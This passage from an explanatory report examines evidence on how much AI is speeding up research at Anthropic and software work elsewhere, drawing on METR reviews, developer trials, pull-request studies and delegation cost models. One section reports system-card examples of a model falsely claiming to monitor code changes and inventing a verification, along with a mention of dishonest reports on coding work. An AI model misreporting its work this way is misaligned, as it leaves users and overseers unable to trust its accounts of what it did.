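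METR examined the survey when it reviewed the part of the risk report on automated research. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never answered the question directly and "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result is that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. An updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), omits this objection because METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording. It keeps several others:

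| Feature of the survey | METR's concern | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer was "<50% chance" | It covers everything from 0 to 50% | Significant |
| Employees judged how AI affects their own work | METR's trials with software developers suggest that people judge this badly | Significant |
| The title and headings mentioned ruling out a higher safety level and abilities "we don't expect to see" | The framing invited a no | Minor |
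| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | They might feel pressure to lower their estimates | Minor |
| There were 16 responses | The sample is small | Minor |

METR uses "significant" for a problem that adds real uncertainty without overturning the main conclusion. It found none that it called "critical".

Anthropic wanted to show that the risk was very low, but the width of the lowest answer alone makes the survey almost useless for that. Sixteen people who all put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who all put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people give any percentage.

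Following up with only some respondents is a problem even if nobody felt pressured. Some of the five may well have misread the question. But if any of the other eleven had imagined a harder threshold than Anthropic meant, the mistake would have gone unnoticed, so the follow-up could correct errors in only one direction. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five strongly, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

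The first answers are arguably more informative than the corrected ones. If the sixteen had been a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, a result of five would be consistent with 11% to 59% of all the company's researchers declining to call a replacement unlikely. Anthropic expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous" with later models.

METR also objected to how Anthropic used the result. Anthropic argued in its risk report that the danger was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation. If agents did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction, research might move much faster, and the danger would be similar.

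Even so, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied mostly on evidence from outside the risk report. METR had run its own tests of the model, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also given METR the model's scores on a capability index and examples of its mistakes, which helped but were not enough on their own.

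METR's agreement therefore doesn't show that the survey justified the conclusion. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, nobody had months of public use to look back on. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report to rely on.

### A different threshold and different evidence

By the time of the February risk report, the threshold had already become much higher. In Anthropic's 2025 policy it concerned one entry-level researcher, whereas the risk report said Opus 4.6 could not automate all the activities needed for research in "key domains", with AI research as the first to watch. A model could now do a junior researcher's job and still fall below the threshold. The survey was still relevant, since a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace a whole laboratory.

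Anthropic also began to rely more on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AI were doing a large part of the company's research, its models should start improving faster, and their scores on the index should reflect this. Mythos Preview, announced in April, was the first model to rise clearly above the old trend. The estimated speedup depended on when Anthropic assumed the change had begun. The index was growing at 1.86 times its earlier rate when measured from Opus 4.5, and at 4.28 times when measured from Opus 4.6. The second figure is based on little more than the gap between two models released two months apart.

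Claude Opus 4.8, a later release, was back on the old line. Because it was less capable than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already assessed, the company saw no need for a new risk report and did less manual testing. Its system card also included a section on how the model fell short of a human researcher. The failures came under headings such as fabrication, skipping a cheap check, and ignoring instructions or corrections:

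- Claude said it was watching over a set of proposed code changes when it wasn't.
- It kept trying to use a function that sounded plausible after the user had corrected it.
- It claimed to have verified which model had produced a transcript, but had made the verification up.
- It produced incomplete solutions based on wrong assumptions.
- It lost track of the main purpose of a test.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards, accepted the reason for omitting a risk report but thought Anthropic should have kept up the manual tests as a matter of habit. He was more struck by the list of failures. He wrote that Anthropic now had to go looking for them, and that most were cases where Claude could have done the work but didn't. A later model, or the same one in a better setup, might stop failing in these ways.

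That is a good reason not to take reassurance about the future from the list. A habit of skipping checks might disappear with the next release, much sooner than an inability to form hypotheses, which might take years to fix. Anthropic was already making progress, since dishonest reports about coding work were about a fifth as common with Opus 4.8.

The distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to give the model a junior's job today. A researcher who leaves an agent to monitor code changes overnight loses a night's work if it only claims to be monitoring them, whatever the reason. Junior researchers skip checks too, though few would claim to have done one they hadn't. How much these false claims count against the model depends on how often they happen, which a handful of chosen examples can't show.

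### METR's investigation

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR published its findings on 5 November.

The main result again comes from Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

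Anthropic had recently given lower figures than METR's. Its September system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and its card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training ended between July and October.

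The unreleased models continued to rise along the steeper line, which makes it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that progress then resumed its old pace. Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that one could still argue this from the public models alone.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. If it means 80% of the extra progress, and progress has doubled, then without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate.

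The estimate may be too high. The index consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" work. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But the estimate would soon be too low if agents took over more of the research and sped it up further.

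METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This finding doesn't show that Anthropic meant to understate it. The risk report covered events only up to 15 July, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the trust that can request an outside review of it had not done so.

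### What Anthropic removed

In the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February risk report, but it let METR publish the review without redactions. For the November investigation, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of what might slow progress. METR could still publish its conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed material.

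Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

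His argument is reasonable for details of training methods, but outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material consisted of such details. They can compare METR's figure of 1.9 with Anthropic's published figure of 1.7, but they have much less information for judging the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust METR's judgment more than it should, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

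### "Twelve times as productive"

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, a far larger figure than METR's. The Indian Express reports this as the average, while Infobae describes it as the upper end.

Such estimates have climbed quickly. The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from a researcher's comments quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong, and the one for Mythos Preview from The Decoder. The Indian Express reports that the October figure was double the one for Mythos 5, so the earlier one must have been about six:

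| Model | Self-reported gain | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Twofold (median), over threefold (mean) | Heavy users |
| Mythos Preview | Fourfold (median) | 130 employees, in March 2026 |
| Mythos 5 | About sixfold | Employees in informal polls |
| Most capable internal model, October 2026 | About twelvefold | Employees in informal polls |

The groups and questions differ, so the table is only a rough guide to the trend. Anthropic thought the true gain from Mythos Preview was somewhat below fourfold. Estimates from outside the company were much lower. METR's *Featured Research* page summarises a survey of 349 technical workers whose median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to two times, and METR doubted the change was even that large.

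METR treated the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person does not produce an equal gain for the company. A researcher may write an analysis script in ten minutes instead of two hours, then wait two days for the training run it will analyse. She may also write 12 times as many scripts because each takes less time, including many she could have done without.

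The polls and the index could still both be right. By Amdahl's law, making 52% of the work 12 times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged makes the whole 1.9 times as fast. Nobody has shown that the work at Anthropic divides this way.

Counts of code raise the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, which the company called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, calculates from this increase that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The condition about quality and concision is demanding, because agents can produce long code very easily.

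### Why a speed-up doesn't fill a junior post

A company can speed up its research a great deal without having an agent that could do anyone's whole job. In the Amdahl example, agents transform about half the work, and people still do the other half. A junior researcher's job may well include work from both halves.

If a company with 100 researchers gained one agent that did everything a junior employee does, at the same pace, its output would rise by only about 1%. But the company could run thousands of copies, so a model that could do the job would probably produce a large speed-up unless computing power ran short. A lack of acceleration is therefore some evidence that no model can do the job. METR used Anthropic's index scores in roughly this way when it judged Opus 4.6. Acceleration is much weaker evidence that a model can do the job, because good tools also speed up work.

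METR's findings at Anthropic fit the description of AI systems as good tools. Employees told its investigators that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That conclusion doesn't rule out AI replacing junior researchers, since companies don't expect their newest researchers to make such contributions.

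After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy, though she did not present this as METR's official view. In 2025, Anthropic had separated that threshold from the one for replacing an entry-level researcher, so even if she is right, it is still unclear whether a model could fill the junior post. A better survey could reduce the uncertainty by asking many more people for an exact percentage. Giving a model a new employee's assignments for three months, and recording what colleagues had to do for it, would be more convincing than any survey.

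## Experiments and field studies of people working with AI

The studies closest to such a trial follow people who use AI in their own work, most of them software developers. Software development suits this research because each stage leaves a dated record. A developer writes a change, a colleague reviews it, the project accepts it, and users eventually receive a new version. AI can speed up one of these stages without speeding up the others.

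### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants worked on established open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience with their project.

The developers listed 246 tasks they were planning to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Random assignment should make the two groups of tasks about equally hard, so a large difference in average completion time probably comes from the AI. When they could use AI, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

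Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20%. On these averages, a developer who spent 119 minutes on a task with AI would have needed about 100 minutes without it, but would have guessed about 149.

Completion time is a demanding measure because, unlike most benchmarks, it includes the time a developer spends writing instructions, waiting for the AI and correcting its code.

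In an earlier trial at Google, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 engineers the same complex task and found that AI made them about 21% faster, though the confidence interval was large (*How much does AI impact development speed?*). The two trials differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the contrast is that METR's developers chose tasks in code they already knew well, so they could often go straight to the right place and make the change themselves. An intern can't do that, so the slowdown applies more to the people who would supervise interns than to interns.

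The tools in METR's trial are now far out of date, so the 19% figure shouldn't be used to describe current ones. The developers' mistaken belief is still relevant because Anthropic's polls also asked people how much faster AI had made them.

### The second trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. Among the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new ones, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

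METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

A few missing tasks of this kind can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI shortens to two hours. Across all ten, AI cuts her time in half, from 38 hours to about 19. If she keeps the long task out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of only 5%.

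The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record how long they spent on each task, because they worked on something else while they waited. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The developers' reluctance to give up AI doesn't prove that it made them faster, because participants in the first trial had also expected AI to save them time. People may also prefer working with AI because it is less tiring, even when it isn't faster.

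One alternative is to randomly assign each developer to work with or without AI for the entire trial. Developers could then no longer choose which tasks are randomized. But even fewer would probably sign up, since they might have to work without AI.

### Code that passes its tests

A developer who uses an agent has to decide whether its code is good enough to keep. METR (2026) compared such decisions with the automatic marking of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. The agent writes a patch, a change meant to fix the problem, and the benchmark runs a set of tests to check whether it works.

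METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. The models ranged from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged into their main code. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

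The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had originally been accepted. Reviewers evidently differ about what is acceptable. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Averaged over the five models, the agents passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, but the maintainers would have merged their patches for only about 21%. Dividing by 68% raises the second figure to about 31%. METR reports a gap of 24 percentage points after this adjustment and concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

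The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection:

- The code was wordy, or didn't follow the project's standards.
- The patch broke another part of the program.
- The patch didn't properly fix the problem, although it passed the tests.

Some of these faults take more work to fix than others. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches. Many of its patches were rejected only for poor code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. This change could still have helped maintainers, since tidying a working patch is usually easier than finding a new solution.

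The comparison with human code puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while developers usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR does not claim that agents cannot write code that maintainers would merge, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems.

METR was lenient in other respects. It removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, though projects normally require them. The problems were also small: the average human patch in the sample changed about 17 lines.

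Automatic tests can also wrongly reject good code. OpenAI explains that tests from open-source projects are sometimes too strict because a developer wrote them to check one particular change, and a different solution might be just as good. METR had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests and found this error in one problem out of 27. That sample is too small to establish how common the error is, but it doesn't suggest that overly strict tests cancel out the lenient ones.

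METR also found, with much weaker evidence, that the tests' pass rate rose faster than the maintainers' merge rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. We can't tell from the study whether the gap has grown or shrunk since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

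In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company would judge progress by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues normally review before it is merged.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

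Other things changed at the company over the same period, so He and colleagues also estimated how much of the increase came from AI. They compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, and used other developers' output in the same months to adjust for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the remaining gain came gradually as she used it more.

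That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and more productive developers may use AI more. Two other statistical methods put the average gain at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant. He and his colleagues argue that these methods attribute too much of the rapid growth in early 2026 to the time period and too little to AI.

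A target also encourages people to improve the number without doing more work, for example by splitting each change into two pull requests. He and colleagues found no sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and minor changes both increased. Longer working hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. But bug fixes per developer grew even faster than features, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code.

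The gain was similar for junior and senior engineers, but it depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers working on mature projects got no speed-up.

The company also had to review three times as many pull requests as before, with only one and a half times as many reviewers. It managed this mostly by handing reviews to AI:

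| Share of pull requests | Before AI use became widespread | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The merge rate stayed fairly steady, falling from 91% to 85%. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

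Neither rate can rule out a gradual decline in code quality. A steady merge rate means little if review has become less strict. The revert rate is more informative because reverts happen after merging, but it reflects only the faults that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. Code can also become harder to maintain without any reverts. Because the company produced about three times as many pull requests, it would have had far more faulty changes to deal with even if the same proportion were faulty.

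*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found some evidence that people review pull requests with traces of AI use less often. In open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with them. The difference vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

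He and colleagues warn that their results are better read as an upper bound than as an industry average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, had many new projects and put no limit on spending. Its bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and the cost of AI per pull request rose more than tenfold. The upper bound applies only to the tools of that period, and better models could raise the gain, particularly if they made review easier.

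### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed work beyond the merged pull request, which is not yet a product. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

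The study covers three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, one kind of agent works alongside her, and another works alone on a task she assigns. Commits, which are saved bundles of related changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers added the first kind of agent, and by 180% with all three. The gains shrank at each later stage:

| Outcome | What it counts | Level after adopting the tools, compared with before |
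|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | The amount of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files | Files the developer changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | Saved bundles of related changes | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | Changes proposed for merging | 2.5 times |
| Projects | Separate projects the developer worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | New versions made available to users | 1.3 times |

The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases, which reports of the study often compare, don't cover quite the same tools. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents can't release software directly. The fairer comparison is between 140% and 30%, which is still a large drop.

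Lines of code are evidently a very poor guide to finished work, which is a further reason to discount Anthropic's count of merged code.

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still do much of the work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They describe each stage with a formula that combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

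(θ·A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on what it receives. If θ is 0.5, 1% more code leads to about 0.5% more output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for less human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3.

With θ at 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%. No amount of code could raise it further, because the reviewers would already be doing all they could.

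This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. The 0.25 estimate also comes from the shrinking gains it is supposed to explain, so it doesn't prove that human effort is the cause. Some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing.

Releases are an imperfect measure too, because a project that publishes a new version every month would show no increase even if it added more features to each one. Demirer and colleagues therefore checked whether people were using more software. They counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and measured use by downloads or user ratings.

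The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four marketplaces. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any marketplace, and a growing share failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't be used to tell which.

It may also be wrong to expect total use to grow, since people have only so many hours to spend on apps. A better accounting app could save its users time without being downloaded more. And the marketplaces don't cover software that companies write for their own use, which many developers work on and which would normally include a research agent's code.

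An intern's supervisor faces the same bottleneck on a smaller scale. If she has an hour a day to check other people's work, an assistant who writes three times as much code can help her only until checking it fills that hour. OpenAI's records of interventions show that agents on long tasks often need some of this time.

### Junior hiring

If AI could already do much of a junior employee's work, employers might be hiring fewer young people, and there is some evidence that they are. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, so employment in the first group was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the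 second. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring, and experienced workers showed no similar gap. The paper does not claim that AI caused the gap, which shrinks when it accounts for education. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, suspects remote work instead, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The gap remains when the paper controls for remote work, but the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* gives another reason to doubt that AI is the cause, which is that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. None of this evidence measures what AI systems can do. Employers may stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to improve, or because senior staff who use AI need less help, even if no system could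 do a junior's job. They may also keep hiring juniors after a system can do the job, if they don't trust it or want to train future senior staff.

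## When delegating to an agent saves time

A supervisor with a task to hand over doesn't need to know whether an agent could hold down a job. She needs to know whether she will get the result with less of her own time. Suppose the task would take her H hours. Writing instructions takes W hours and checking the result takes R. The agent succeeds with probability p, and whenever it fails, she notices and does the whole task herself. Her expected time is:

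expected time = W + R + (1 − p)H

Delegating saves time if this is less than H, which means:

p > (W + R) / H

This is a simplified model made for illustration. It does not come from a study, though other writers have used similar models.

A worker who delegates an eight-hour task to an agent might spend half an hour writing instructions and an hour checking the result, then do the task herself if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 43% of the time, her expected time is 0.5 + 1 + 0.57 × 8, or about 6.1 hours. She saves almost two hours on average, even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds. The break-even success rate is 1.5/8, or about 19%. On tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI's agents were below that rate in March 2026 but well above it by October.

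Her actual time can be far from the average. The task takes her an hour and a half if the agent succeeds and nine and a half hours if it fails, which is longer than it would have taken without the agent. If the work is due by the end of the day, it may make sense for her to do it herself.

### Failures that nobody notices

The supervisor may not catch every failure. Suppose one failure in ten gets past her and later takes 40 hours to fix, on top of the eight hours it takes to do the task properly. This happens on 5.7% of tasks and adds about 2.3 hours to the average. Her expected time rises to about 8.3 hours, so delegating no longer saves time, and the break-even success rate rises from 19% to 46%.

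People rarely know how much time they will lose to a missed error. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, therefore recommends calculating the break-even point, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra share of tasks with an undetected error. In the example, 1.94 hours divided by 0.057 is 34 hours, so delegating saves time overall if the time lost to a missed error is less than 34 hours. The example assumes that the worker makes no mistakes when she works alone. If she does make some, the limit would be higher.

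Lijo applies this to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly and gave it to consultants. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Judged by time alone, AI would have looked like a success, since it saved 11.5 minutes per task. But it also led to 24.5 more errors per hundred tasks, so it was worth using only if a wrong answer would take less than about 47 minutes to fix. These error rates are weak evidence about current agents, because GPT-4 is long out of date and the task was selected for its weaknesses.

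Reading through an agent's steps is an unreliable way to catch errors. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they checked an agent's work by reading a long list of its actions with summaries in between. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors, so how long checking takes depends on the software as well as the task.

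Lijo calculates how many error-free drafts a supervisor would need to see before she could stop checking an agent's work. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it wastes ten hours, checking is worthwhile whenever more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below that, she would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. She would arguably have to start the count again after a new model release.

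### Why 50% can be enough

At a 50% success rate, delegating the eight-hour task saves time as long as checking takes less than three and a half hours. If the task is to write a program and the supervisor can compare its output with known answers in ten minutes, her expected time is about 4.7 hours. If the task is to summarise a set of papers and she can only check the summary by reading the papers for four hours, her expected time is 8.5 hours, and she would save time by writing it herself.

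She could also skim the summary in ten minutes, which would bring her time back down to 4.7 hours, not counting any failures she misses. If skimming catches only half of the failures, it saves no time overall once a missed one sets her back more than about 13 hours.

Short tasks leave less time for checking. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, written by a business school professor, gives the example of a one-hour task that takes half an hour to check, and advises delegating it only if the chance of success is "very high". On the simple model, the break-even success rate is 58% if the instructions take five minutes to write. That is lower than the advice suggests, but delegating to an agent that succeeds half the time would still lose time on average.

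Another agent could do some of the checking. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) includes 45 tasks in which models found and corrected errors in completed audit documents. All ten models raised the average score, but some documents were worse after the review. Lijo tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. It caught every wrong figure when its instructions gave the true error rate. When they gave the rate as 3%, it checked much less, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure afterwards. A supervisor who relies on an AI reviewer therefore needs to know roughly how often the first agent fails.

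### GDPval's estimate

OpenAI's researchers made a similar calculation for GDPval's tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues imagined an expert who tries a model once, reviews the result and does the task herself if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the time the model takes, and w is its win rate, not counting ties. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task, by their own estimates, which other professionals checked. Reviewing a deliverable took 109 minutes, based on how long graders spent the first time they saw a task. At median wages for each occupation, the average task cost $361 to complete and $86 to review.

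In a second scenario, the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. If she never gives up, her expected time is (M + R)/w. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated both scenarios for four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5, because they could not get cost estimates for the other companies' models. A ratio above 1 means that using the model was faster or cheaper than the expert working alone:

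| Model | Win rate | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost, one try | Cost, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

Experts take 109 minutes on average to review a model's output and 404 minutes to do the task themselves, so delegating saves time only if the model's win rate is above 109/404, or 27%. GPT-4o falls well short of that, and o4-mini only just exceeds it. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts and 474 times as cheap if nobody checked its work, but it saved them only about 44 minutes per task once they reviewed its output and redid the work that wasn't good enough.

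The figures for repeated tries are less reliable because they assume the average win rate holds for every task. If GPT-5 won 78% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, its average would also be 39%, but an expert who kept retrying the second half would never finish. METR's repeated runs suggest that agents tend to fail the same tasks each time. Patwardhan and colleagues, however, think their formula is too harsh on the models, because an expert would improve her instructions after each failure and review faster.

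They also note that the formula leaves out the time spent reviewing the expert's own work, the chance that her work is unsatisfactory, and the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The formula has no term for writing instructions either, because every GDPval task comes with a finished brief. *ACEM* (2026), a model for estimating the cost of software projects that use agents, has a similar gap. It counts hours of review and rework but does not estimate the cost of planning separately.

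The estimate depends most on the assumption that the expert starts over whenever the model fails to win. Lijo replaces this with a range, from failures that take no time to fix to failures that require a complete redo, and finds that GPT-5 could make experts 1.12 to 3.56 times as fast. Even if every deliverable were perfect, experts would be no more than 3.56 times as fast, because they would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each one. For experts willing to accept usable but inferior work, the speedup was probably well above 1.12. If at most 18% of GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use, as its graded failures suggest, these experts would have been about 2.2 times as fast.

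### Review time in 2026

Newer models fail less often, so review takes up a larger share of the remaining time. With GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9%, GPT-5's running time and the same 109 minutes of review, the formula gives a speed-up of about 2.3. One Useful Thing similarly estimates that GPT-5.2 saves three hours on a seven-hour task, assuming a 72% success rate and an hour of review. The formula gives a saving of four hours before counting the time to write instructions, so the estimate seems to include about an hour for that.

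The graders' 109 minutes may not be the right review time for either calculation. A supervisor might need less time because she already knows what she asked for, while graders had to read an unfamiliar brief and compare at least two deliverables. But she might check the work more carefully because, unlike them, she is responsible for the result.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who used AI on GDPval's 220 public tasks took about 23% less time than experts working alone, after weighting occupations by their share of the economy. The times with AI include setting up the task, prompting, monitoring, reviewing, correcting and waiting for the AI.

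The experts may have used some of the time they saved to produce better work. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, matched or beat the AI-assisted deliverables only about half as often as the unassisted ones. But another AI model judged the work. It agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 comparisons they checked, and its ratings may have been biased toward the style of AI-assisted work. The 23% is a better guide to time than the formula's 2.3 because it covers the whole process, though it doesn't separate review from the other steps.

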